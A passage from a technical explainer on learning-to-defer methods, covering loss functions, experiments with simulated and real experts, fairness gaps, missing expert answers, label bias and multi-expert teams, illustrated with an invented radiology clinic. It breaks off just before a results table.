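The loss with the extra label only partly solves the problem of a limited classifier, because its first term trains the classifier on every case, including those it will hand over. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add a weight, α, to the first term on cases the expert got right. Setting α to 1 leaves the loss unchanged, and lowering it to 0 means the classifier learns only from cases the expert got wrong.

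They tried this on 200 randomly generated versions of the two-group problem, with a simulated expert who used the best possible line for one of the groups. At α = 0, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than with staged training, and about as accurate as a system that knew which group each case belonged to. It was no better than staged training at α = 0.5 or at α = 1, the setting with a consistency guarantee.

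The loss is no longer consistent for any other α. Suppose the clinic trains with α = 0.5 and has unlimited data, and its reader's chance q of being right on a given scan is the same whichever label is true. If the likeliest label has posterior probability m, its weight falls from m to m × (0.5q + 1 − q), while the weight on deferral is still q.

| Group | Weight on the likeliest label | Weight on deferral | Deferral divided by label |
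| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: clear | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| B: faint | 0.44 | 0.90 | 2.05 |
| C: poor image quality | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1.26 |

Deferral has the higher weight in every group, so the system sends all 1,000 scans to the reader. The clinic gets 900 right instead of the 926 it would get at α = 1. It can fix this by deferring only when the deferral output is at least twice the label's output, which sends only group B to the reader. Mozannar and Sontag recommend a version of this fix, choosing both α and the threshold by testing them on cases held out of training. The fix works in the clinic because the faint scans still have the highest ratio of deferral output to label output, which may not hold in general.

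### Simulated experts on photographs and tweets

Mozannar and Sontag's main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a network that classified 90.5% of the test photographs correctly on its own. They kept this network weaker than it could have been because they wanted to compare training methods rather than set a record. Their simulated expert always classified the first k of the ten categories correctly and guessed at random on the others. The table gives system accuracy for four values of k. The last column shows results for Mozannar and Sontag's version of the loss that Madras and colleagues used.

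| Categories the expert knows | Extra label, α = 1 | Extra label, α = 0.5 | Staged training | Loss of Madras and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 93.7% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 97.3% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| 9 | 97.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 95.1% |

An expert who is perfect on five categories and guesses on the rest is right only about 55% of the time, yet adding such an expert raised accuracy by about three points. The gain over staged training was about one point, and at α = 1 it disappeared for the strongest experts. Setting α = 0.5 helped with those experts by making the system lean towards deferring whenever the expert is right, which loses little when the expert is perfect on whole categories. A real radiologist's accuracy would rarely differ so sharply between categories.

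With the loss function of Madras and colleagues, the system almost never deferred to experts who knew seven or fewer categories. During training, the classifier's loss on the training photographs fell to zero while the expert's stayed the same. The classifier therefore looked better than the expert everywhere, although it still made errors on new photographs.

The extra label helped most when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs, system accuracy was 70.1% for joint training and 62.3% for staged training. The staged system answered 73% of the photographs itself and got 59% of those right, while the jointly trained system answered only 36% and got 72% of those right. Mozannar and Sontag point out that staged training has to fit two networks and their method only one.

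For hate speech, they used the same 24,783 labelled tweets as Okati and colleagues, but replaced the human answers with simulated experts. They set each expert's accuracy separately for tweets that another model judged to be in African-American English and for the other tweets. The first expert was right 90% of the time on both kinds of tweet, and two others were right 90% of the time on one kind and 75% on the other. With the first expert, the system reached 93.4% accuracy after training with the extra label and 93.2% after staged training, compared with 88.3% for the classifier alone and 89.8% for the expert alone.

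Mozannar and Sontag also measured disparity, the gap between the two kinds of tweet in how often harmless ones were wrongly flagged. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3.1 for the expert. The combined system had a larger gap than either, at 45 points after staged training and 29.4 points after training with the extra label.

An invented example shows how deferring to a fair expert can widen a gap. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 50 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 27 of 100 other harmless tweets, a gap of 23 points. It defers the tweets it is unsure about, and the expert corrects 25 errors on the other tweets but only 3 on those in African-American English, because the classifier was confident in most of its errors there. The error rates are now 47% and 2%, a gap of 45 points, even though both groups have fewer errors. The same thing happened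 to the surgical ward's patients when the model refused only the scans it was unsure about.

The gap can also be smaller with the staged system. With the expert who was worse on tweets that were not in African-American English, it was 15 points, compared with 23 for the system trained with the extra label. Neither method was reliably fairer, and the difference did not show in the combined system's accuracy, so an organisation would have to measure the gap on the whole system.

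### Estimates above 100%

The extra-label loss also gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, q. At the minimum, p(defer) = q/(1 + q), so q = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). For the faint scan, this is 0.47/0.53, or about 90%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that a trained network can give deferral an output above one half, which makes the estimate exceed 100%. An output of 0.6, for example, gives an estimate of 150%.

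In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test photographs. Even with those estimates capped at 100%, the estimated accuracy differed from the true accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

An impossible estimate of the human reader's accuracy, such as 150%, can still send a case to the right place, because the system checks only which output is highest. The error matters when someone needs the estimate itself. For example, a clinic that pays for each reading should defer only when the reader's advantage over the model is worth the fee, and it can't judge that from an impossible estimate. Standard methods for correcting a classifier's confidence are hard to apply here, because softmax makes the deferral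 output depend on all the others.

Verma and Nalisnick's repair trains K + 1 separate yes/no classifiers on top of the same network. One for each label learns whether that label is right, and one for deferral learns whether the expert is right. Write g for the raw score of each classifier and φ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), which is small when g is large and positive. The loss on a case is

φ(g(y)) + Σ φ(−g(i)) over the other labels + φ(g(defer)) if the expert was right, or φ(−g(defer)) if not.

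The estimate of the expert's accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−g(defer))), which always lies between 0 and 1. For the faint scan, minimizing the loss gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the labels and 0.9 for deferral, which are the probabilities themselves. This loss is also consistent, but a trained network's label probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick add that such classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or one label is rare.

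In the CIFAR-10 test, the average difference between estimated and true accuracy fell from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points. On 10,015 images of skin lesions, the expert was a second network that also received details such as the patient's age and sex, and it was right 74% of the time. The estimates of the expert's errors were again much more accurate with the one-vs-all loss than with the extra-label loss. On skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, overall accuracy with the one-vs-all loss was about the same or better. All of these experts were simulated too.

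### Guarantees for limited models

The consistency guarantee applies to models flexible enough to represent any rule, and simpler models can fall short of the best possible system. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with artificial data on which one straight line for the classifier and another for the rejector would give a system with no errors. On these data, the extra-label loss reached 89.1% accuracy, and the one-vs-all loss and staged training each reached 91.8%.

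The extra-label loss fails because it penalises even a perfect pair. On a case that the expert gets right, the network has to split its output between the true label and deferral, so the loss can never be lower than −log ½ − log ½, or about 1.39. A pair that defers this case with full confidence has an enormous loss, although it makes no error. Mozannar and colleagues change the loss to

−log( p(y) + [expert right] × p(defer) ),

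leaving out a constant factor. If the expert was right, the network can now put its output on the label, on deferral or on any mix of the two and pay nothing. If the expert was wrong, it still has to learn the label. A perfect pair can bring this loss as close to zero as one likes by scaling up its raw scores. The loss is therefore realizable-consistent, which means that if some classifier and rejector in the chosen class make no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. It reached 97.9% on the artificial data. The loss of Madras and colleagues has the same guarantee and did even better there, at 99.2%, but it reached only 55.0% on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, where the new loss reached 79.5%. The guarantee concerns the exact minimum, and training may not find it.

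Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast method can always find the best classifier and rejector, even when both are straight lines. Suppose a patient needs treatment exactly when two tests are both positive, and each test is a straight-line boundary in the data. If the expert always answers "no", a perfect system can use one line as the classifier and the other as the rejector, deferring whenever the second test is negative. A fast method for training such a system would therefore also find both lines from the data, which computer scientists have already proved to be hard. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that, if the conjecture holds, no fast method can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 50%, even when a perfect pair exists.

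For small problems, a slow method can find the exact classifier and rejector that together do best on the training cases. It gives every training case two yes/no variables, t for whether the classifier is wrong and r for whether the rejector defers. The classifier's contribution to the system loss on that case is t × (1 − r), which equals the larger of 0 and t − r. Rewriting the product this way makes the whole problem linear, so commercial optimisation software can solve it. Limits on the number of deferrals, or on differences in error rates between groups, can be added as extra constraints. With 1,000 training cases and some noise in the data, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the extra-label loss 21.4%. The exact method was still above the optimum because the best pair on the training cases isn't necessarily the best on new ones.

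Mozannar and colleagues could not show whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that a family of losses published in 2024 has both guarantees. One member, for a single expert, replaces the logarithm with a plain difference:

1 − p(y) − [expert right] × p(defer).

Averaged over cases that look the same, this loss is 1 − Σ η(i) p(i) − q × p(defer). It is lowest when the whole output goes to the most likely label or to deferral, depending on whether that label's posterior or q is larger. For the faint scan, the output on deferral is then 1 and the average loss is 0.1, the reader's error rate. But an output of 1 doesn't show whether the reader is right 85% or 99% of the time. A clinic that has to weigh the reader's advantage against a fee would still need a separate estimate of that advantage.

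### Adding deferral to a trained model

A clinic that has bought a classifier usually can't retrain it. Mao and colleagues call this the two-stage setting, where the classifier is fixed and only the rejector, the function that picks who decides, is trained. They treat the classifier as one more expert, so the loss on a case is the cost of whichever expert the system picks. Earlier surrogate losses for this setting were realizable-consistent only when the costs were constant. Mao and colleagues extend the guarantee to costs that depend on who is right.

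With a fixed classifier, a training case helps train the rejector only if exactly one of the classifier and the expert is right. Suppose the clinic's model and reader err independently. Of the 200 faint scans, the reader alone is right on 36 and the model alone on 16, so deferring all 200 gives 20 more correct answers. On the other 148, it makes no difference who decides. Of the clinic's 1,000 double-read scans, only about 149 are useful for training the rejector.

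A compromise between leaving the classifier alone and training everything together is to train a network in the usual way and then fine-tune it briefly with a deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag did this on more than 200,000 chest X-rays. Their simulated radiologist was always right when the image showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. They scored each system by its AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. The fine-tuned system's best score was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than that of staged training, depending on the condition. With this radiologist, thresholding the classifier's own confidence did worse than both. It matched staged training only when the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on every X-ray, as expected, since there were then no differences in the radiologist's accuracy to learn.

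Unlike a fixed classifier, one trained for deferral may learn to neglect the cases it normally hands over. Mozannar and colleagues warn that it may then make many errors on those cases, so the clinic can't fall back on it if the radiologist is ill. They offer a version of their loss that also trains the classifier on every case. The classifier then works better alone, but there is no longer a guarantee that a perfectly trained classifier and rejector form the best possible pair.

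### The same methods with human answers

Most of the gains so far were measured with simulated experts, whose weaknesses depend on a category, a dialect or a visible object. Mozannar and colleagues also compared the methods on nine tasks with answers from real people. The noisy photographs come from one set of about 1,200 images at four levels of added noise. The table gives system accuracy.

| Task | Confidence-only rule | Staged training | Extra label | One-vs-all | Loss for perfect pairs |
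| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting reoffending | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Photographs, noise 80 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Photographs, noise 95 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Photographs, noise 110 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
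| Photographs, noise 125 | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

The confidence-only rule did best on four of the nine tasks, more than any other method, and it beat the extra-label loss on eight. It had trailed the three deferral losses by four to five points on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who knew five categories. Many of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much. One test photograph in the noisy set accounts for about 0.4 points, though each figure averages five random splits of the data.

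One likely reason for the change is that people and classifiers often find the same cases hard, so an expert-aware rule has less to exploit. Another is that the datasets are small, with about 1,000 to 25,000 cases, and a rejector learns only from cases that either the person or the classifier gets right, but not both. For hate speech and the X-rays, the human answer also came from one of the annotators whose consensus set the true label, which may make people look more accurate than they are.

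Mozannar and colleagues advise trying staged training first because it is simple, and say that it often beats the confidence-only rule. In their table, it did so on only three of the nine human tasks. A clinic would therefore do better to start with a confidence threshold, and to train an expert-aware rejector once its records show that the radiologist's accuracy varies between scans in a way that can be predicted from the image.

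## When the expert's accuracy is known only from a few cases

The clinic's table gives the radiologist's accuracy on each group of scans as if it were known exactly. A real clinic would have to estimate it from a limited number of past readings, so its deferral rule would compare the model's accuracy with a figure that may be wrong.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The clinic has an estimate, q̂, of the reader's true chance q of being right on a case. It defers when q̂ is at least m, the model's chance of being right. If q and q̂ are both above m or both below it, the clinic makes the best choice despite the error in its estimate. If m lies between them, the clinic gives the case to whichever of the reader and the model is less likely to be right, and the chance of a correct answer falls by |q − m|.

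On the faint scans of group B, the reader is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. If the clinic estimates the reader's accuracy at 99%, it still defers these scans, so the error does no harm. But if it estimates 78%, it leaves all 200 to the model. Group B was the only group worth deferring, so the clinic then defers nothing and gets 906 scans right instead of 926.

Suppose the estimate of the expert's accuracy comes from 50 past readings of faint scans with a known diagnosis. Its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points, so about 95% of such estimates fall within 8 points of the true 90%. That margin is nearly as large as the 10-point gap between the expert and the model. An estimate below the model's 80% would wrongly favor the model, but it requires at least 11 errors in 50 readings. That happens about once in 100 samples, so 50 readings of faint scans are just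 about enough to tell that the expert is more accurate.

But if the 50 readings include each kind of scan in its usual proportion, only 10 are of faint scans. The table shows how often the clinic would then make the wrong choice for each group.

| Group | Past readings | Chance of the wrong choice | Right answers lost if wrong | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: clear | 35 | 17% | 21 | 3.5 |
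| B: faint | 10 | 7% | 20 | 1.4 |
| C: poor image quality | 5 | 59% | 5 | 3.0 |

The clinic gets about 918 scans right on average, which is better than the model alone but worse than the 921 it would get by deferring groups B and C based only on the model's confidence. An expert-aware rule can do worse than a confidence-only rule just because the clinic has too few readings to estimate the expert's accuracy well.

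Small gaps are hard to detect, but missing one does little harm. Estimating the reader's accuracy on group C to within the 5-point gap would take about 400 readings of poor-quality scans, and the clinic would gain only 5 right answers per 1,000 scans.

### What uncertainty should change

A clinic with only a rough estimate of a reader's accuracy shouldn't automatically defer to her less. Suppose her accuracy on faint scans could plausibly be anything from 75% to 95%, with an average of 85%. For a single decision, only the average matters, because the chance that she reads the next scan correctly is the same as if the clinic knew her accuracy was exactly 85%.

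Uncertainty does affect how the clinic should calculate that average. Suppose other radiologists are right on 88% of faint scans, and the clinic gives this knowledge the weight of 40 readings. If the new reader gets 39 of 50 right, her own record is 78%, but the combined estimate is (0.88 × 40 + 39) / 90, or 82%, and the clinic still defers. The risk is that she really is worse than her colleagues. A reader whose true accuracy is 75% might get 37 of 50 right, which gives a combined estimate of 80.2%. The clinic would defer to her too, and get 10 fewer scans right. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) similarly builds prior knowledge about experts into a Bayesian model, and describes it as essential when data are scarce.

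Uncertainty also affects which readings are worth collecting, since another reading is useful only if it might change the decision.

### Filling in the missing answers

The basic form of joint training can't use cases the expert hasn't answered, and a common remedy is to predict the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with CIFAR10H, a set of human answers to the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Fifty online workers had labelled each photograph, and the simulated expert drew its answer at random from those fifty. This expert was right 95.2% of the time on average, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses.

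The researchers used half of these photographs for training and half for testing, and they had another 50,000 training photographs with true labels but no human answers. Their procedure was:

1. On the 5,000 photographs with human answers, train a model to predict whether the expert errs. A yes/no prediction is enough for the extra-label loss.
2. Use this model to mark each of the other 50,000 photographs as one the expert gets right or wrong.
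3. Train the classifier and rejector together on all 55,000, using the extra-label loss.

They compared this with training the network on the 50,000 photographs and then fine-tuning it on the 5,000, and with staged training on the same data.

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on the cases it kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filling in missing answers | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
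| Fine-tuning on the 5,000 | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Staged training | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

Staged training did no better than the expert alone. Filling in the answers did about a point better, but the expert looked at 48% of the photographs instead of 21%, so the comparison isn't at equal human effort. The gap between filling in and fine-tuning is about as large as the variation between runs. The table implies that the expert was right on only about 93% of the photographs deferred under the best method, which suggests these photographs were harder than average for people too.

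This method uses a point estimate. Once the model has marked a photograph as "expert right", training treats the mark as if the expert had labelled that photograph correctly. Suppose the model thinks the reader has a 75% chance of being right on each of 100 unread faint scans. Marking each scan with the likelier outcome makes her look right on all 100, so the system would learn to defer them, even though the classifier is right on 80% of them.

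Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, reduced the number of human answers needed much further. They first train a network on all the images with their true labels, and use it to turn each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. A small model then uses these lists and the few available expert answers to learn when the expert is right. It also learns from images without expert answers. If it is confident about a slightly altered image, it uses its prediction as the label for a strongly altered copy and trains on that. Finally, it creates an artificial expert answer for every remaining image, using the true label if it predicts that the expert is right and a random wrong label if not.

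One experiment used CIFAR-100 and a simulated expert who knew 60 or 90 of the 100 categories. With expert answers for only 120 of the 40,000 training photographs, the extra-label loss reached about 99% of the accuracy it had with answers for all of them. On chest X-rays, 12 answers from a real radiologist were enough for each of three deferral methods to reach about 99% of its accuracy with a full set of answers. In both cases, the combined system did better than the classifier or the expert alone.

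But 99% of the accuracy can be much less than 99% of the gain from deferring. In the clinic, deferring adds 20 right answers, for a total of 926. A system with 99% of that total would get 917 right, a gain of only 11.

In the X-ray experiment, the model may also have learned that the radiologist is usually right, but little about where the errors are. Hemmer and colleagues scored its predictions of when the radiologist was right with a measure that combines how often a prediction of "right" is correct with how many of the right answers the model finds. The score was 92.6 with 12 answers and 92.0 with 500, and at 12 answers it didn't vary between runs. Since the radiologist is right 91% of the time, a model that always predicted "right" would get about the same score. On CIFAR-100 the scores improved with more answers, but there the researchers had given the simulated expert clear strengths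 and weaknesses.

Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether artificial answers made the system less fair, and found no evidence of a systematic increase in bias. But compared with training on a full set of real answers, the accuracy gap between age groups grew for all three deferral methods, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The gap between men and women shrank for two methods and grew slightly for the third.

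### Keeping the probabilities

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, criticise filling in answers before training, because errors in the first phase can grow in the second. They treat each missing answer as a hidden variable and train everything together, repeating two steps:

1. For each case that an expert hasn't answered, calculate the probability of each answer the expert might have given, using the current model of that expert and the true label. Also calculate how probable it is that each expert, or the classifier, should decide the case.
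2. Update the classifier, the rejector and the models of the experts, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

A 75% chance that the reader is right then counts as 75%, which avoids the problem with the 100 faint scans.

Nguyen and colleagues removed a share of the experts' answers at random and measured the area under the curve of system accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. The table shows results with 70% of the answers missing. The "ignored" column gives results for a simple method that, during training, passes a case only to experts who answered it. The answers for the tissue and mouse bone images came from real people, and those for the photographs came from simulated experts.

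| Data | Nothing missing | Missing answers ignored | Missing answers filled in | Missing answers as hidden variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 2 experts | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Tissue images, 2 experts | 89.5 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| Mouse bone images, 8 experts | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

Filling in the missing answers did slightly worse than ignoring them on the first two datasets. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to their simulated experts, whose errors were random within a category. The filling-in methods assume that an expert gives similar answers to similar images, which was often false here. A clinic would probably have the same problem if its radiologist's mistakes depended on something the image doesn't show.

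On the mouse bone images, every method did better with 70% of the experts' answers missing than with all of them. The eight experts had similar accuracy, between about 80% and 85%, and their accuracy in training didn't carry over reliably to the test images. With all the answers, the system favoured the expert with the best training record, but with 70% missing, a simple version of it favoured a different expert. When experts are about equally good, the best record is partly luck, and a rule based on point estimates will send too many cases to the person who has it.

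The hidden-variable method accounts for uncertainty about each missing answer during training, but the trained rejector is still a single fixed rule that doesn't adjust for how many answers it learned from.

### Choosing which cases the expert should answer

The methods so far use whichever answers are available, but the clinic could get more out of 50 readings by choosing the scans. The model is already right on 98% of group A, so even a perfect reader could add only 14 right answers there. If the clinic leaves group A to the model and has the radiologist read only 25 faint scans and 25 poor-quality ones, it makes the wrong choice for group B in 3% of samples and for group C in 38%. Its average total rises from 918 to 923 right answers, with no extra reading time.

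Charusaie and colleagues designed a training method that asks for the expert's answers on selected cases. It first looks for the boundary between cases the expert gets right and cases the expert gets wrong, then trains a classifier and rejector to fit it. Suppose a reader is always right when an image's sharpness is above some unknown level and always wrong below it. If the clinic sorts 1,000 scans by sharpness and repeatedly asks the reader about the middle remaining one, each answer rules out half of the remaining scans, so about 10 answers locate the boundary. Ten randomly chosen scans would usually locate it less precisely. Real readers make scattered mistakes, so the clinic would need several answers around each point.

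With several experts, the clinic also has to choose whom to ask. Standard methods query every expert on each training case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) instead select which experts to query on each case, assuming that the true labels are already known. Both approaches aim to use expert time only for the answers that training needs. The result is again a fixed rule that makes no separate allowance for doubt about the expert when a new case arrives.

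### A radiologist the system has never seen

A rejector trained on one radiologist's answers may defer the wrong scans to the radiologist on the next shift. Averaging over all the radiologists only partly solves this. Suppose two radiologists share the clinic's shifts equally, and one is right on 95% of faint scans and the other on 75%. Their average of 85% is higher than the model's accuracy, so a rule based on the average defers faint scans to both. On the weaker radiologist's shifts, this gives 10 fewer right answers per 1,000 scans than leaving the faint scans to the model.

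In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) give the rejector a second input called a context set, which contains a few cases with the current expert's answers and the true labels. The system trains on many experts and their context sets, so it learns how an expert's past answers relate to their accuracy on new cases. A clinic could get the context set by having a new radiologist read some old scans before starting work.

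They tested two ways of using the context set. The simpler one trains the system for the average expert and then fine-tunes it on the new expert's answers. The other uses a network that converts the context set into a short numerical summary, which the rejector takes as input along with the image. A variant of that network gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so the system can still send a radiologist who is poor overall the one kind of scan they are good at.

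The researchers simulated three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a group of difficult cases on which the classifier could do no better than chance. A system trained for the average expert deferred the same cases regardless of which expert was available. With context sets of 60 answers, the adaptive system never deferred to the worst expert and deferred all the difficult cases to the best one.

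Tailor and colleagues tested the system on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, using simulated experts who always recognised certain categories. Some of these experts had not appeared in training. Context sets had 50 answers, or 140 for the skin lesions. The adaptive system clearly outperformed the one for the average expert when the experts had very different strengths, and its advantage shrank as they became more alike. The version with the summary network lost its advantage on traffic signs and skin lesions when the researchers capped the share of deferred cases, unless the experts differed greatly.

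Giving fifty answers can take an expert a lot of time. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case in which the average radiologist read 50 scans a day. At that pace, a context set would take one to three days of work. For a radiologist who has worked at the clinic before, the clinic could use existing records if someone has confirmed the diagnoses.

The basic summary network averages over the context set, so the same mix of answers gives the same summary whether there are 5 of them or 50. The summary is therefore closer to a point estimate than a measure of uncertainty. When the researchers removed the context set, the system answered nearly 99% of the photographs itself. They call this safe because the system has no information about the expert. In the invented clinic, the same behavior would lose the 20 right answers from group B, because even an average radiologist reads faint scans better than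 the model. The fine-tuned version still treats an unknown expert as average, which would be the better default in the clinic.

### True labels that come from the same experts

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that learning to defer often has unrealistic requirements, including a human prediction for every case and true labels that are independent of the people whose accuracy the system is estimating. The methods above reduce the need for human predictions, though much of the evidence for them comes from simulated experts. The paper adds that neither learning to defer nor its alternatives deal with limited capacity or changing conditions.

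The label requirement is the more serious of the first two, because collecting more answers doesn't meet it. If the clinic's only record of the diagnosis is the radiologist's own report, her measured accuracy is 100% in every group. The model's measured accuracy is then the rate at which it agrees with her, which is 74% on faint scans if their errors are independent. The rule would defer all 1,000 scans to her. She would get 900 right, and the 100 errors would not appear in the records.

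A panel that includes the clinic's reader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the "true" label is the majority answer of three radiologists, including her. All three are equally accurate, and their errors are independent of one another and of the model's.

| Group | Model's true accuracy | Reader's true accuracy | Model's agreement with panel | Reader's agreement with panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
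| A: clear | 98% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| B: faint | 80% | 90% | 78% | 91% |
| C: poor image quality | 60% | 55% | 51% | 75% |

The panel is nearly always right on clear and faint scans, so its labels do little harm there. On the poor-quality scans (group C), it is right only 57% of the time, and the reader often agrees with it because she has one of its three votes. She therefore looks far better than the model on these scans when she is worse, so the clinic defers group C and gets 5 fewer answers right. The bias is largest on hard cases, which are also the cases a deferral system is most likely to send to a person.

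The best solution is to use a label that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the scan, such as a laboratory test. If no such label exists, the clinic can compare each reader with a panel that excludes her. On group C, a reader would agree with a panel of three equally good colleagues 50.7% of the time, and the model would agree with that panel 51.5%. This ranks the two correctly, but the gap is too small to detect in practice.

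According to *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (2025), a method called LECOMH can train on experts' noisy labels alone, without true labels. Comparing experts' labels can reveal individual mistakes but not shared ones, as with the doctors who graded the eye scans.

### Outcomes that appear only for some decisions

Even a reliable test can make a radiologist look more accurate than she is if the clinic runs it only on the patients she calls sick. Suppose the test is a biopsy, and a very cautious radiologist reads 200 faint scans, half of them from sick patients. She calls 50 of the sick patients sick and everyone else healthy. The biopsies confirm all 50, so her record looks perfect, but she has missed the other 50 sick patients. Her true accuracy is 75%, below the model's 80%. The clinic could find this out by following up a random sample of the patients she called healthy. In a sample of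 20, about 7 would turn out to be sick.

Deferral adds another gap in the records, because the clinic sees the radiologist's answer only on scans it sends her. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* describes a setting where the system always sees the true outcome but sees an expert's answer only if it pays for it. The system can then check its own model on every case, but it learns about the expert only when it asks.

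This makes underestimating the expert worse than overestimating her. If the clinic overestimates her accuracy, it sends her more scans, and the new readings correct the estimate. If it underestimates her accuracy on faint scans at 78% and stops deferring them, it gets no new readings and may never discover the mistake.

The clinic can correct this by continuing to send her a few scans at random. If it sends her 10 of every 200 faint scans and she reads 18 of the next 20 correctly, her record rises from 39 out of 50 to 57 out of 70, or 81%, and deferral resumes. If the estimate of 78% had been right, she would have given 0.4 fewer right answers on these 20 scans than the model, on average. The clinic could avoid even that loss by recording her answers but using the model's, although the reading would take her just as long.

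In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), Montreuil, Dang and colleagues build randomness into a system that learns as cases arrive. After each decision, the system finds out only whether the chosen decision-maker was right. They prove that over T cases, the extra loss compared with the best rule of the kind they consider grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on extra loss per case therefore shrinks as cases accumulate, but halving it takes eight times as many cases, or four times as many under a condition that limits how noisy the labels are. The proof assumes a consistent source of truth for judging both the model and the experts, so it doesn't cover a clinic whose only evidence about a radiologist's accuracy is her own reports.

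## Several experts, limited hours and fatigue

A clinic with several radiologists has to decide whether to defer a scan and, if so, which radiologist should read it. The best rule still gives each case to the expert or model most likely to be right. We write q_j(x) for the chance that expert j is right on case x.

Suppose the invented clinic hires a specialist who is more accurate than its radiologist on every group.

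| Group | Scans | Model | Radiologist | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: clear | 700 | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| B: faint | 200 | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| C: poor image quality | 100 | 60% | 55% | 75% |

The rule leaves group A with the model and sends groups B and C to the specialist. The clinic then gets 945 scans right, 19 more than the best division without her.

### Training a system for a team

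Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extend the two main single-expert losses to a team. In the extra-label version, each expert gets a separate deferral output, so a network for K labels and J experts has K + J outputs. The loss on a case is

−log p(y) − Σ_j [expert j right] × log p(defer to j).

The one-vs-all version adds one yes/no classifier per expert, which learns whether that expert is right. Both losses are consistent.

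With the extra-label loss, the estimate of expert j's accuracy is p(defer to j) divided by one minus the sum of all the deferral outputs. An error in the deferral output for one expert therefore distorts the estimates for all the others. Verma and colleagues showed this with four simulated experts, one of whom guessed at random. As the other three became more accurate, the extra-label network's estimate of the guessing expert's accuracy got worse, while the one-vs-all estimate stayed accurate.

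They also trained systems with two to ten simulated experts, adding a more accurate one each time. On images of skin lesions and galaxies, the extra-label system was sometimes less accurate than a classifier working alone, but the one-vs-all system never was. Better estimates didn't always lead to better decisions. In a test with 20 identical simulated experts, the extra-label system was more accurate than the one-vs-all system.

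If asking several people takes little time or money, the system can use the majority's answer. Verma and colleagues choose a group of experts separately for each case, so that it contains the best expert at least 90% of the time. They tested this on photographs with ten simulated experts. When only one or two of the ten were reliable, this method was correct about 90% of the time, compared with less than 80% for always asking the five top-ranked experts. With three or more reliable experts, the two methods did equally well.

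### When adding experts lowers accuracy

Adding an expert can't make the best possible system worse, because the system can ignore the new expert. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that trained systems can get worse. For systems trained with the extra-label loss, they trace the problem to the outputs the network learns. At the loss's minimum, each label's output is its posterior probability divided by 1 + Σ q_j, and the sum grows as experts are added.

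Suppose a faint scan has two possible labels, with posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. With one expert who is right 90% of the time, the label outputs are 0.42 and 0.11. With ten such experts, they are 0.08 and 0.02. The right label still has the higher output, but the gap has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.06, so a network learning from limited data confuses the two labels more easily. Adding experts therefore makes the classifier worse on the same scans.

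For each training case, their fix includes in the loss only the expert with the highest current deferral output among those who got the case right. The sum in the denominator then becomes the chance that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. For the faint scan, the label outputs are at least 0.40 and 0.10 however large the team is.

A simpler version of the loss would use the expert with the highest output, whether or not that expert was right. But this loss jumps when two experts swap places at the top and only one of them was right, which makes gradient descent unreliable.

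The table shows system error rates for the smallest and largest teams. The ImageNet experts were simulated, and each specialised in a few breeds of dog. The answers for the mouse bone images came from real annotators.

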